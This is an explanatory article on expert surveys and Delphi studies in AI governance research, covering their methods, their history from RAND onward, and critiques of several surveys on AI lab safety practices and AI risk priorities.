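# Expert elicitation and Delphi studies in AI governance research

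## What expert elicitation and Delphi studies are

Expert elicitation is any planned procedure for collecting specialists' judgments and using them as evidence. Its best-known form is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds. Between rounds, panelists see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies the laws, institutions and company practices that steer AI, rely on these methods because they often have to advise on dangers that have rarely or never occurred.

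Suppose a health regulator must decide whether hospitals need new defences against AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A criminal could use an agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its records until the hospital pays. Criminals have done this without agents for years, so the regulator has some data. But agents may change who can carry out such attacks and how fast, and the regulator can't wait for many of these new attacks before deciding. The developer of a model with strong hacking skills faces the same lack of data before releasing it. Both can consult experts on hospital networks, AI models or criminal gangs.

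The people consulted mostly supply opinion, in the sense used by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where Delphi began. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey ranked the information used in decisions by how much evidence supports it. Knowledge has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation has almost none, and opinion is the wide band in between, where people have some grounds for a belief but a fair chance of being wrong. Dalkey complained that analysts had good methods for handling knowledge but left everything else to the "wisdom" of decision-makers, which he called "opinion with charisma" in a footnote. Elicitation is an attempt to handle opinion methodically.

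### One question, six methods

When a regulator wants to know how great the danger is that an AI agent will shut down a hospital, the answer it gets depends heavily on how researchers question experts.

In a single-round expert survey, experts answer a questionnaire once, without seeing one another's answers. Researchers might send 200 security specialists the statement "AI agents pose a serious threat to hospitals" and report that 70 percent agree. This method is quick and cheap, and the experts cannot influence one another. But a regulator reading the result cannot tell whether the other 30 percent know something the majority does not, or read "serious" differently. *Being Human in 2035*, a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses a survey of this type. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the center asked experts three multiple-choice questions and one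 open-ended question about AI. The center calls the survey nonscientific because it did not select the experts at random, so the percentages cannot safely be generalized beyond the people who replied.

In a Delphi study, the same specialists would answer, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. A specialist who rated the threat low because hospitals keep offline backups might learn from a colleague's comment that many do not. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes how to use either a survey or a Delphi study to grade a company's safety framework, the document in which an AI developer explains how it will manage the dangers of its models. In the survey, graders score each criterion and give their reasons. In the Delphi study, they do the same, then read the pooled scores and anonymized reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can change their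 scores. The Delphi study exposes graders to arguments they had not considered, but it takes much more time and coordination.

A Policy Delphi is a Delphi study that aims to bring out the range of views on a policy question rather than reach agreement. Murray Turoff introduced it in 1969 and explained it in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). The regulator's question would now be about remedies. Panelists would rate options such as compulsory offline backups, hacking tests before a model's release, or liability for developers, and give the best case for and against each. A study that ends with the panel still split has not failed if the regulator now knows every serious option and understands why people disagree about it.

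In numerical elicitation by a protocol, researchers collect quantities, usually probabilities, through a fixed series of steps. A phrase like "serious threat" is too vague to assign a probability to, so researchers have to define a specific event, for example that before the end of 2028 an AI agent forces at least one British hospital to close its emergency department for 24 hours. Each expert then estimates how likely the event is, often with a lower and an upper bound, and the researchers combine the estimates using a rule they chose in advance. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is one example. The method overlaps with Delphi, since a Delphi panel can estimate probabilities too.

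In a forecasting tournament, organizers would ask many forecasters to predict the same event along with dozens of others, wait for the deadlines to pass, and score everyone on accuracy. Entrants need not be specialists. Some are superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions. A tournament works only for questions whose answers will be clear by a known date, so it could not be used to judge whether the regulator was right to make backups compulsory.

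In community consultation, researchers ask people affected by a technology what they know and want, choosing participants for their stake or experience. For the hospital question, these would be nurses who have worked through a computer failure on paper charts, or patients who depend on a dialysis schedule. Researchers would ask them how a day without records affects a ward and which precautions would get in the way of care, but would be unlikely to ask for the odds of an attack.

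### Some terms

The panel is the group of people whose judgments a study collects, and the sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) e-mailed a sampling frame of 203 specialists in European AI policy and heard from a panel of 29 over two rounds. Such a low response rate matters because people who reply may think differently from those who do not.

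A Likert scale is an ordered set of answers, such as the five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely" that Ojanen and colleagues gave their panel. The distance between steps is not fixed, so an average of 3.7 is less exact than it looks.

Aggregation means combining several people's estimates into one. Suppose five experts put the chance of the hospital attack at 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent. The median, or middle value, is 10 percent, and the mean is 21.4 percent. A regulator who acts on anything above 15 percent would intervene if they used the mean but not if they used the median.

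Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, about one in five of them happens. A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration, because an expert who gives an attack a 10 percent chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens.

### The four features of a classic Delphi

Each feature of a Delphi study addresses a problem that arises in committees. Khodyakov (2023) lists four features: anonymity, data collection in repeated rounds, feedback to participants, and a statistical summary of the group's response. Dalkey counted three because he treated rounds and feedback as one.

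Anonymity keeps the most talkative panelist from deciding the group's answer. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) cites psychological studies in which the person who talked most tended to sway the group, although success in influencing others had no significant correlation with competence in the problem. If panelists write their answers privately, a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without either of them knowing it. The researchers usually know who gave each answer. Ojanen and colleagues, for example, hid panelists' identities from one another but kept track of names because they needed to know who had answered twice.

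Repeated rounds let people change their minds without losing face. Turoff noted that committee members often refuse to abandon a position they have taken in public. A Delphi panelist who lowers an estimate from 60 to 30 percent between questionnaires does so privately.

Controlled feedback reduces what Dalkey called noise, the talk in a meeting that serves somebody's interests or wanders off topic. In a typical RAND exercise, the researchers sent back the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers). They asked anyone well outside that range for reasons, then circulated the reasons and collected replies. This process gives the researchers a lot of power. Linstone and Turoff's list of reasons Delphi studies fail includes organizers who impose their own view of the problem, summarize badly, or ignore disagreement until the dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus.

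Early experiments gave mixed results on whether feedback improves accuracy more than simply reconsidering one's answers. Dalkey's 1967 paper describes a trial in which 11 people who reconsidered their answers without feedback ended up as accurate as 23 people who had received it. In two later experiments, which Dalkey reported in 1969, groups improved only after receiving feedback. The groups were small and answered questions from almanacs, so the case for feedback is reasonable but not overwhelming.

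Delphi panelists don't have to agree, because the researchers compute the group's answer, usually the median, from everyone's final estimates, including the outliers. In a committee, someone must eventually give way so that the group can sign one text. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel's estimates. If the truth lies above the median, every estimate at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those make up at least half of all the estimates. The same reasoning applies if the truth lies below. A regulator who cannot tell the good experts from the bad therefore does better to use the median than to pick one expert at random. But Dalkey noted that a group has at least as much misinformation as one person, as well as at least as much information, and the median doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

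Dalkey also compared the full Delphi procedure with group discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered twenty questions like "How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965?", with each group answering half the questions by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7. The difference was not statistically significant, though other experiments of the period also tended to favor questionnaires.

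Many studies that carry the Delphi name drop or change one of the method's features. The workshop in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* includes the face-to-face discussion that Dalkey wanted to avoid. Ojanen and colleagues gave their panel only general findings from the first round and let new people join for the second. Linstone and Turoff would have accepted such variation, since they declined to define the method tightly and called it "more of an art than a science". The label alone is therefore weak evidence of what the researchers did.

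### From RAND to AI

Delphi began in the early 1950s in work for the US Air Force. The first study was about the choice of bombing targets, which kept the method out of public view for a decade. According to Linstone and Turoff, it became known outside defence through a forecast that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. They asked experts about developments ten to fifty years ahead in six areas, including automation. Companies began using the method to forecast technology, and public bodies tried it on education, transport and health. In 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished or under way. Five years later Linstone and Turoff thought the total might have passed a thousand.

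AI became a subject of Delphi studies largely through fields that already used the method. Medical researchers asked panels how AI would change pathology by 2030, and education researchers asked about AI and academic integrity. The British government commissioned a Delphi study on the skills people will need and published it among the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Skills for Life and Work* reports. Other studies came from foresight, the organized study of possible futures. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), researchers invited 32 experts to name the most important research topics in AI forecasting and then rate them for importance and feasibility; 15 took part. Stahl and colleagues (2023) ran a three-stage Delphi on AI, ethics and human rights, hoping to find agreement, but found no clear consensus.

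In *The future of artificial intelligence* (2025), Alon and colleagues reviewed recent Delphi studies of AI. Later that year, Ojanen and colleagues cited this review and remarked that "very few if any" Delphi studies had dealt with AI governance and its specific mechanisms, such as transparency rules. Most covered a single sector, and those that touched on policy or ethics kept to broad principles. Ojanen and colleagues had a reason to stress this gap, since their own study was meant to fill it. Still, the gap means that much of the experience with Delphi and AI comes from asking what the technology will do in a clinic or a classroom, and rather little from asking which rules a government should adopt.

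### Facts, forecasts and choices

That difference matters because an expert's authority depends on the kind of question. Researchers ask panels what is true, what will happen, and what should be done.

Whether today's models can break into the software that hospitals run is a factual question. A specialist who has tested this knows more than one who hasn't, and can publish the results so that doubters can repeat the tests. For questions like this, an expert panel is a stopgap until good test results are public.

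Nobody has run a test that shows whether an AI agent will force a hospital to close its emergency department before the end of 2028. Technical knowledge helps in forecasting this, but the answer also depends on hospital budgets, police work and what criminals find profitable, and no single specialty covers all of that. A job title is poor evidence of skill at such questions, so it is better to judge forecasters by their past forecasts where a record exists.

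A security specialist can help decide whether hospitals should have to buy offline backups with money from patient care by estimating what the backups cost and how many attacks they would blunt. But the specialist has no special standing on how many delayed operations a safer network is worth. Turoff went further, arguing that a policy issue has no experts at all, "only informed advocates and referees", and that it would stop being a policy issue if analysis could settle it to everyone's satisfaction.

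Dalkey was more hopeful about value judgments. Dalkey observed that executives who list goals for their company would not accept that any other list would do as well, so they must think theirs is in some sense correct. Dalkey proposed to test for this by checking that answers are not scattered at random, that they converge after feedback, and that two similar groups reach similar judgments. But similar groups may agree because of what their members have in common. Two panels of security engineers, for example, may well agree about backups because they have the same training and are not patients waiting for surgery. Dalkey also mentioned some evidence that people hardly change their answers after feedback when they are stating personal values.

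A single statement can express both a forecast and a value judgment, so careful researchers ask about each separately. Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel to rate statements for both probability and desirability. One statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. Of the roughly twenty people who answered, 86 percent called this desirable or very desirable, and 28 percent called it likely or very likely. Asking only whether panelists agreed with the statement would not have separated their hopes from their expectations.

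MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 panelists judged how important various AI risks are, how much harm each could come to cause, and who should deal with them. Knowledge of AI gives the panelists at least some advantage in predicting how severe a risk could become. It gives them much less advantage over everyone else in judging who should deal with it, because that is partly a question about fairness and power.

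## What an expert survey of best practices measures

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-round survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. They invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to say what the companies developing the most advanced AI should do to make it safe, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The answers record what a small field thought soon after the release of GPT-4. Researchers who ran later surveys borrowed from the study's design and compared their own results with its findings.

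Respondents were asked to rate 50 statements, 20 of them optional, about what "AGI labs" such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A typical statement was that labs should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. Respondents answered on a five-step Likert scale from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), or chose "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Respondents gave about 45 ratings each on average, so they spent roughly 15 seconds on a statement.

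On average, 85.2 percent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each statement, and 4.5 percent of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices reached 98 percent agreement, including third-party audits, risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote of "overwhelming support" in *New Survey*, a summary they published that June.

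Support was weakest for practices that would require a lab to hold back a model, warn others about it or let rivals examine it. The statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model had a mean of 0.4, and was the only one of the 50 statements that fewer than half of respondents agreed with. Letting researchers from other labs examine models scored 0.7. The statement that labs should notify people whom a model will harm had a mean of 0.9, just below "somewhat agree". That mean excludes the 22.2 percent of those who answered it who chose "I don't know". Another 16.7 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

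### From agreement to best practice

Schuett and colleagues had a simple model of how safety practices become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators follow. They wanted the survey to help with the emergence of best practices. But getting from "98 percent of experts agree that labs should commission audits" to "audits are best practice" takes several premises:

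1. The respondents were agreeing to the same thing.
2. They agreed because they thought the practice would reduce risk.
3. They would still agree after counting what it costs.
4. They had good grounds for thinking it works.
5. No practice missing from the list would do the job better.

The wording makes it doubtful that respondents were agreeing to the same thing. One expert who supports audits may picture a two-week check by a consultancy that the company pays, while another may picture a government inspector who can block the release. The statements also gave no dates, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have thought of the present and others of the time when AGI is near.

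Several statements contain a qualifier that leaves little to disagree with. Under these statements, labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Nobody disagreed with the statement on safety restrictions, but someone who thinks today's restrictions are far too tight and someone who thinks they are far too loose can both strongly agree with it. By contrast, the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones specifies something a company would have to give up. It drew the most disagreement, 16.2 percent.

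On 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, the researchers held a workshop where they asked about obstacles to best practices, which the ratings left out. They invited the same 92 experts, and 21 came. Although survey respondents almost unanimously favored audits, workshop participants mentioned a lack of criteria for judging audits and dangerous-capability tests. They also mentioned the lack of an agreed definition of AGI, competition between labs, antitrust law, and the fear that a risk a lab reports could become evidence against it in court.

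Respondents may have agreed with the statements for reasons other than thinking the practices reduce risk. The researchers took the statements partly from what labs already did or planned to do, and partly from published proposals and conversations with colleagues. In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper, both favorable overall. The second evaluator worried that the survey was circular because labs were approving of practices that came from labs. Lab employees, about half of the respondents, did give the highest ratings, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues read this as stronger endorsement from the people closest to the technology, but the same pattern would appear if people tend to approve of what their employer already does.

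The reported significance level (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence for that gap between the sectors. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares each observation in one group with each observation in the other and counts how often the first group's is higher. With 25 lab employees and 13 academics there are only 325 pairs of people, but the paper reports a count of 325,295, so the test must have treated each rating as a separate observation. A lab employee who tends to agree with most statements then contributes about 45 high scores, which are not independent evidence about what lab employees think.

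Circularity cannot explain the whole result either. Third-party audits scored 1.8, although Schuett and colleagues found that only OpenAI had announced plans to commission them. Emergency response plans and pre-training risk assessments both scored 1.6, and the researchers found no public sign that any lab had either. Lab employees also supported pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities less than others did (1.4 against 1.9), but the difference was not statistically significant.

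None of the statements mentions a practice's downsides. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists two main limitations: too many respondents were safety-minded, and it is hard to infer real-world implementation from abstract agreement. The evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. Respondents could also endorse all 50 practices without choosing between them. If researchers asked doctors whether hospitals should keep offline backups, rehearse working on paper and replace old scanners, most would probably say yes to each, but their answers wouldn't help a hospital manager who could afford only one of the three decide which one to fund.

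The researchers did not ask the experts for reasons, so it is impossible to judge whether they had good grounds for their answers. An expert who has seen an audit catch a dangerous flaw and one who assumes that AI audits work like bank audits both count as "strongly agree". Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Schuett and colleagues could not tell whether respondents thought notifying other labs was undesirable or merely unrealistic. When 25.5 percent answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management (managing all of an organization's risks together), the researchers concluded that many did not know the term. The experts who were unsure about warning affected people may have doubted that a lab can identify them in advance, or may never have thought about it.

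The list was also incomplete. When asked what was missing, respondents proposed another 50 practices, as many as were on the original list. These included protecting whistleblowers, setting up internal review boards, and letting citizens' assemblies discuss how much risk is acceptable. Nobody rated these proposals, so the survey cannot show whether experts would have preferred them to the practices that scored 98 percent.

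Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but called the result "a feature, not a bug", because it shows which practices have enough support to be worth working out in detail. This is a good defense of using the survey to set an agenda. If a third of the experts had opposed audits in principle, it would have been premature to draft an auditing standard. The same argument is a weaker defense of the paper's suggestion that regulators could use the findings to decide which provisions to write into law. The paper also concludes that labs need to improve their risk management, but one objection in the Unjournal evaluations is that this is hard to derive from the results. Experts' support for a board risk committee, for example, is little evidence of how well a lab without one handles risk.

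The survey shows that in spring 2023 most of the practices met almost no opposition in principle from the experts surveyed. This was useful because a company could no longer easily excuse inaction by claiming that specialists disagreed about whether to test models before release.

### Asking what works

In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed experts on what would reduce harm, rather than on what labs should do. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), they invited 303 experts and received 76 complete replies, while another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. The respondents included specialists in critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, as well as AI safety.

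The researchers compiled a list of measures from the literature, including the 2023 survey, and refined it to 27 after a workshop. Experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each person was asked for 108 ratings. They could also mark a measure as not feasible and explain their answers in writing. Finally, they chose the ten measures they thought would together reduce risk the most.

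Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information received the highest ratings, with 70 to 91 percent agreement depending on the risk. When experts picked ten of the 27 measures, third-party audits were the most popular choice, included by 64 percent. Unlearning, a set of techniques for removing harmful abilities from a trained model, was the least popular, at 9 percent. Random picks would have included each measure 37 percent of the time, a baseline for the last column below. The measures in the two surveys correspond closely but are not worded identically.

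| Practice | Mean agreement that labs should do it, Schuett and colleagues (-2 to 2) | Agreement that it is effective, lowest and highest of four risks, Uuk and colleagues | Share including it in their ten, Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | 62–87% | 64% |
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91% | 55% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 | 70–86% | 53% |
| Deployment in stages | 1.3 | 51–62% | 41% |
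| Rewards for reporting flaws | 1.5 | 41–64% | 32% |
| Checks on customers' identity | 1.4 | 39–70% | 29% |
| Registering large training runs | 1.1 | 32–46% | 18% |
| Emergency plans or drills | 1.6 | 34–64% | 16% |

Asking about effectiveness distinguished the measures somewhat better than asking about agreement. In 2023, the average practice had 85 percent agreement, so most scored near the top. In 2024, the average measure had about 65 percent agreement for critical sectors and about 52 percent for democratic processes. Asking about specific risks also revealed differences that a general question would have missed. For example, 63 percent of experts thought advanced information security would reduce disruption of critical sectors, but only 36 percent thought it would reduce discrimination, which is reasonable because securing a model does not reduce the bias in its answers.

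Asking experts to choose ten measures separated the measures more sharply. In 2023, no respondent disagreed that labs should check the identity of customers who use powerful models. A year later, only 29 percent of experts put such checks among their ten, fewer than would be expected if they had picked at random. These results are compatible, because a person can favor a measure and still think that ten others matter more. A company with limited staff needs to know which measures experts think matter most, as well as which ones they favor. But a low share in a forced choice does not show that a measure is useless, and Uuk and colleagues warn that some differences between the ratings and the choices may come from inconsistent answers to a complicated questionnaire.

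The question's wording may not be the only reason for the better separation. The 2024 panel came from more fields, and the experts had seen another year of AI development. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to randomly assign members of the same panel to one version or the other.

Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, carried out well and overseen by a competent regulator. This made the answers easier to compare, because respondents didn't have to guess how well a company would carry out an audit, for example. But it excluded many of the ways a measure can fail, and several participants objected that everything depended on these "ifs". The researchers accept that the ratings may be too optimistic. They also warn that agreement that a measure is effective is not an endorsement of it, because the questions left out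 costs. Even so, they recommend that regulators mandate independent audits and incident reporting, which requires judging that the benefits are worth the costs.

Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91 percent of experts considered each measure technically feasible. They counted everyone who did not mark a measure "not feasible" as considering it feasible, including people who answered "I don't know". Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, and many of those comments were doubtful. Some said, for example, that methods for assessing a model's risks before training were still immature.

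The survey's roughly 120 pages of written reasons are probably its most useful product for anyone designing a rule. Experts who favored risk assessments before deployment often added that an assessment's value depends on who carries it out, since a company that wants to launch a product has a motive to find it safe. Those who favored incident reporting compared it to aviation and wanted near misses included, but one warned that regulators could receive more reports than they could handle. Unlike a mean score of 1.9, these comments suggest specific provisions for a rule, such as requiring an independent assessor or limiting what companies must report.

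Both surveys put audits and risk assessments near the top, but the second does not independently confirm the first. Noemi Dreksler worked on both papers, many of the second survey's measures came from the 2023 list, and at least three people appear in both published lists of respondents.

### Asking what to do first

Later researchers asked about priorities, usually by having experts rate the same item on two scales. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. They took some inspiration from the 2023 survey but defined their terms much more tightly. They called a research area important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

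The two ratings often diverged. Access control and interface hardening, which means protecting the points where people and programs connect to a model, scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. The raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much in this area, though importance ratings alone would have made it look like an excellent use of the money.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas and got 53 replies. They encouraged people to rate only subjects they knew, so some areas had very few ratings. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by multiplying the two averages, and if one of those three people had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree" on importance, the area would have dropped from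 first place to sixth. They advise readers to treat the results as directional.

People who rate their own specialties also have an incentive to rate them highly, especially when the question is whether the field deserves another $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers who ran it could not check for this. They consider it a strong signal that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but that result is unsurprising, since the respondents were rating subjects they had chosen to work on.

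*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which used structured interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, also found that ranking priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness produces different lists. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance but was not among the six most cost-effective priorities. A shared hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by Irregular, the security company that led the work, adds that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

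Irregular sells red teaming and security assessments, and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for high-end red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from this recommendation, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers so they could look for bias in the method. This financial interest is a reason to check who chose the options and wrote the questions before relying on the scores, though it does not make the ranking wrong.

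Forced ranking has spread beyond safety research. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) discusses a survey of American security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 72 percent of respondents ranked deliberate misuse of AI among their top three threats to national security. The survey covered threats rather than lab practices, but because respondents could choose only three, the 72 percent figure is more informative than if they could have called every threat serious.

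The near-unanimity found in 2023 might also disappear with a different panel. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks AI poses and which methods would best address each. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but some unexpected common ground. This is only a prediction, but it concerns the choice between methods for a specific risk, which the 2023 statements did not require.

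### From survey answers to rules

Several of the 2023 practices soon became company commitments. Uuk and colleagues report that leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would use external red teaming, share information about risks and reward outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies moving more broadly from voluntary principles toward specific requirements for evaluating, deploying and safeguarding models.

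Some practices are now law in parts of the United States. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Incident reporting was on the 2023 list, with a mean of 1.7. The annual audits may turn out to be closer to the list's governance audits, which scored 1.3, than to its pre-deployment audits of individual models, which scored 1.8. Whistleblower protection was not on the list and appeared only among respondents' suggestions. The 2024 survey included it, and 54 percent of experts put it among their ten.

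This record does not show that the 2023 survey changed company policy or law, since labs were already following or planning some of the practices when the researchers wrote the statements. Adoption also does not show that a practice works. Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes, and mandatory incident reports could supply some of it. Recorded incidents tend to rise when reporting becomes compulsory, even if AI has become no more dangerous, so researchers would have to allow for this.

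## How a Delphi study arrives at consensus

The surveys of best practices recorded what experts thought before they had heard one another's reasons. In a Delphi study, panelists have heard those reasons by the last round, and researchers often report that the panel has reached a consensus. The value of that consensus depends on why panelists changed their answers between rounds and on the rule the researchers used to define consensus.

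### Three rounds on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the Delphi study of 272 panelists mentioned earlier, whose panelists also judged who is most vulnerable to each AI risk. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, took their 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average panelist claimed expertise in about eight risks.

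In the first round, in September 2025, panelists divided 100 points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points represented the chance that harm from the risk would reach each level over the next five years. A table defined the levels in ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, democracy and privacy.

Suppose a panelist gives the five severity levels 5, 15, 40, 25 and 15 points. This puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent and the expected severity, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5, at 3.3. If the panelist could choose only one level, the answer would be "substantial", and the study would have no record of the 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

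Panelists spread 100 points twice for each risk, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Panelists also used five-step scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk, how responsible each kind is for addressing it, and how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are. Someone who rated eight risks in full gave 224 of these ratings and spread 100 points 16 times.

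In October the panelists saw histograms of everyone's answers and their colleagues' anonymous comments, with a summary by a language model above the comments. One panelist quoted a line from such a summary, about experts who think AI lacks real goals, and argued against it at length. The summaries had become part of the debate, so an error in one could have misled its readers. Linstone and Turoff's warning about organizers who summarize badly also applies to software, although panelists could check the summaries against the original comments.

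The survey form already contained each panelist's earlier answers, which saved a great deal of time because panelists only had to enter changes. As a result, an unchanged rating may come from someone who either reconsidered and kept it or skipped it without reconsidering. The third round, in November, repeated the process with the second round's results, and 214 of the 272 panelists (79 percent) completed all three rounds.

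### What the panel answered

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual. The number of raters is the number of panelists who claimed expertise in the risk.

| Risk | Raters | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
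| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

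The expected severities are so close that their order means very little. The catastrophe estimates are further apart, but their intervals overlap heavily. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the panel's answers and measuring how much the average changes. An interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent describes how the average might differ with another panel drawn in the same way. It doesn't account for the possibility that AI specialists as a group worry too much or too little.

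Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it. The interval for false information extends below 10 percent.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or higher. Expected severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. This fall is hard to interpret because the scenario description was one sentence long, and panelists may have imagined very different policies. The same panelists also rated both scenarios, and leaving their ratings unchanged in the second would have implied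 that mitigation was useless. One panelist noticed that their own estimates had shifted by about five percentage points and wondered how much of the shift came from a preference for round numbers.

The panel assigned responsibility mainly to organizations it considered less vulnerable to the risks. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but affected stakeholders got 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Saeri and colleagues point out that responsibility and vulnerability are divided in the same way in aviation and medicine, but that those industries also have binding standards and liability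 rules that give the responsible parties a reason to be careful.

A single rating of "responsibility" covered whether an actor ought to address the risk, whether it is able to, and whether it helps cause the harm. A panelist who rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud explained that blaming them would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. This panelist may have agreed with everyone else about what regulators should do and disagreed only about what "responsible" means.

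The panel was far from agreeing on priorities. Each of the 272 experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as most concerning. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by expected severity, so the ranking also depends on the question asked.

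### Where to draw the line

A consensus threshold turns a spread of answers into a yes or a no. In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues declare consensus on a rating of vulnerability or responsibility if it passes two tests:

1. At least 90 percent of answers lie within one point of the median.
2. More than 60 percent of answers lie exactly on the median.

A panel with a large dissenting minority fails the first test, and a panel whose answers are spread evenly over three neighboring steps fails the second.

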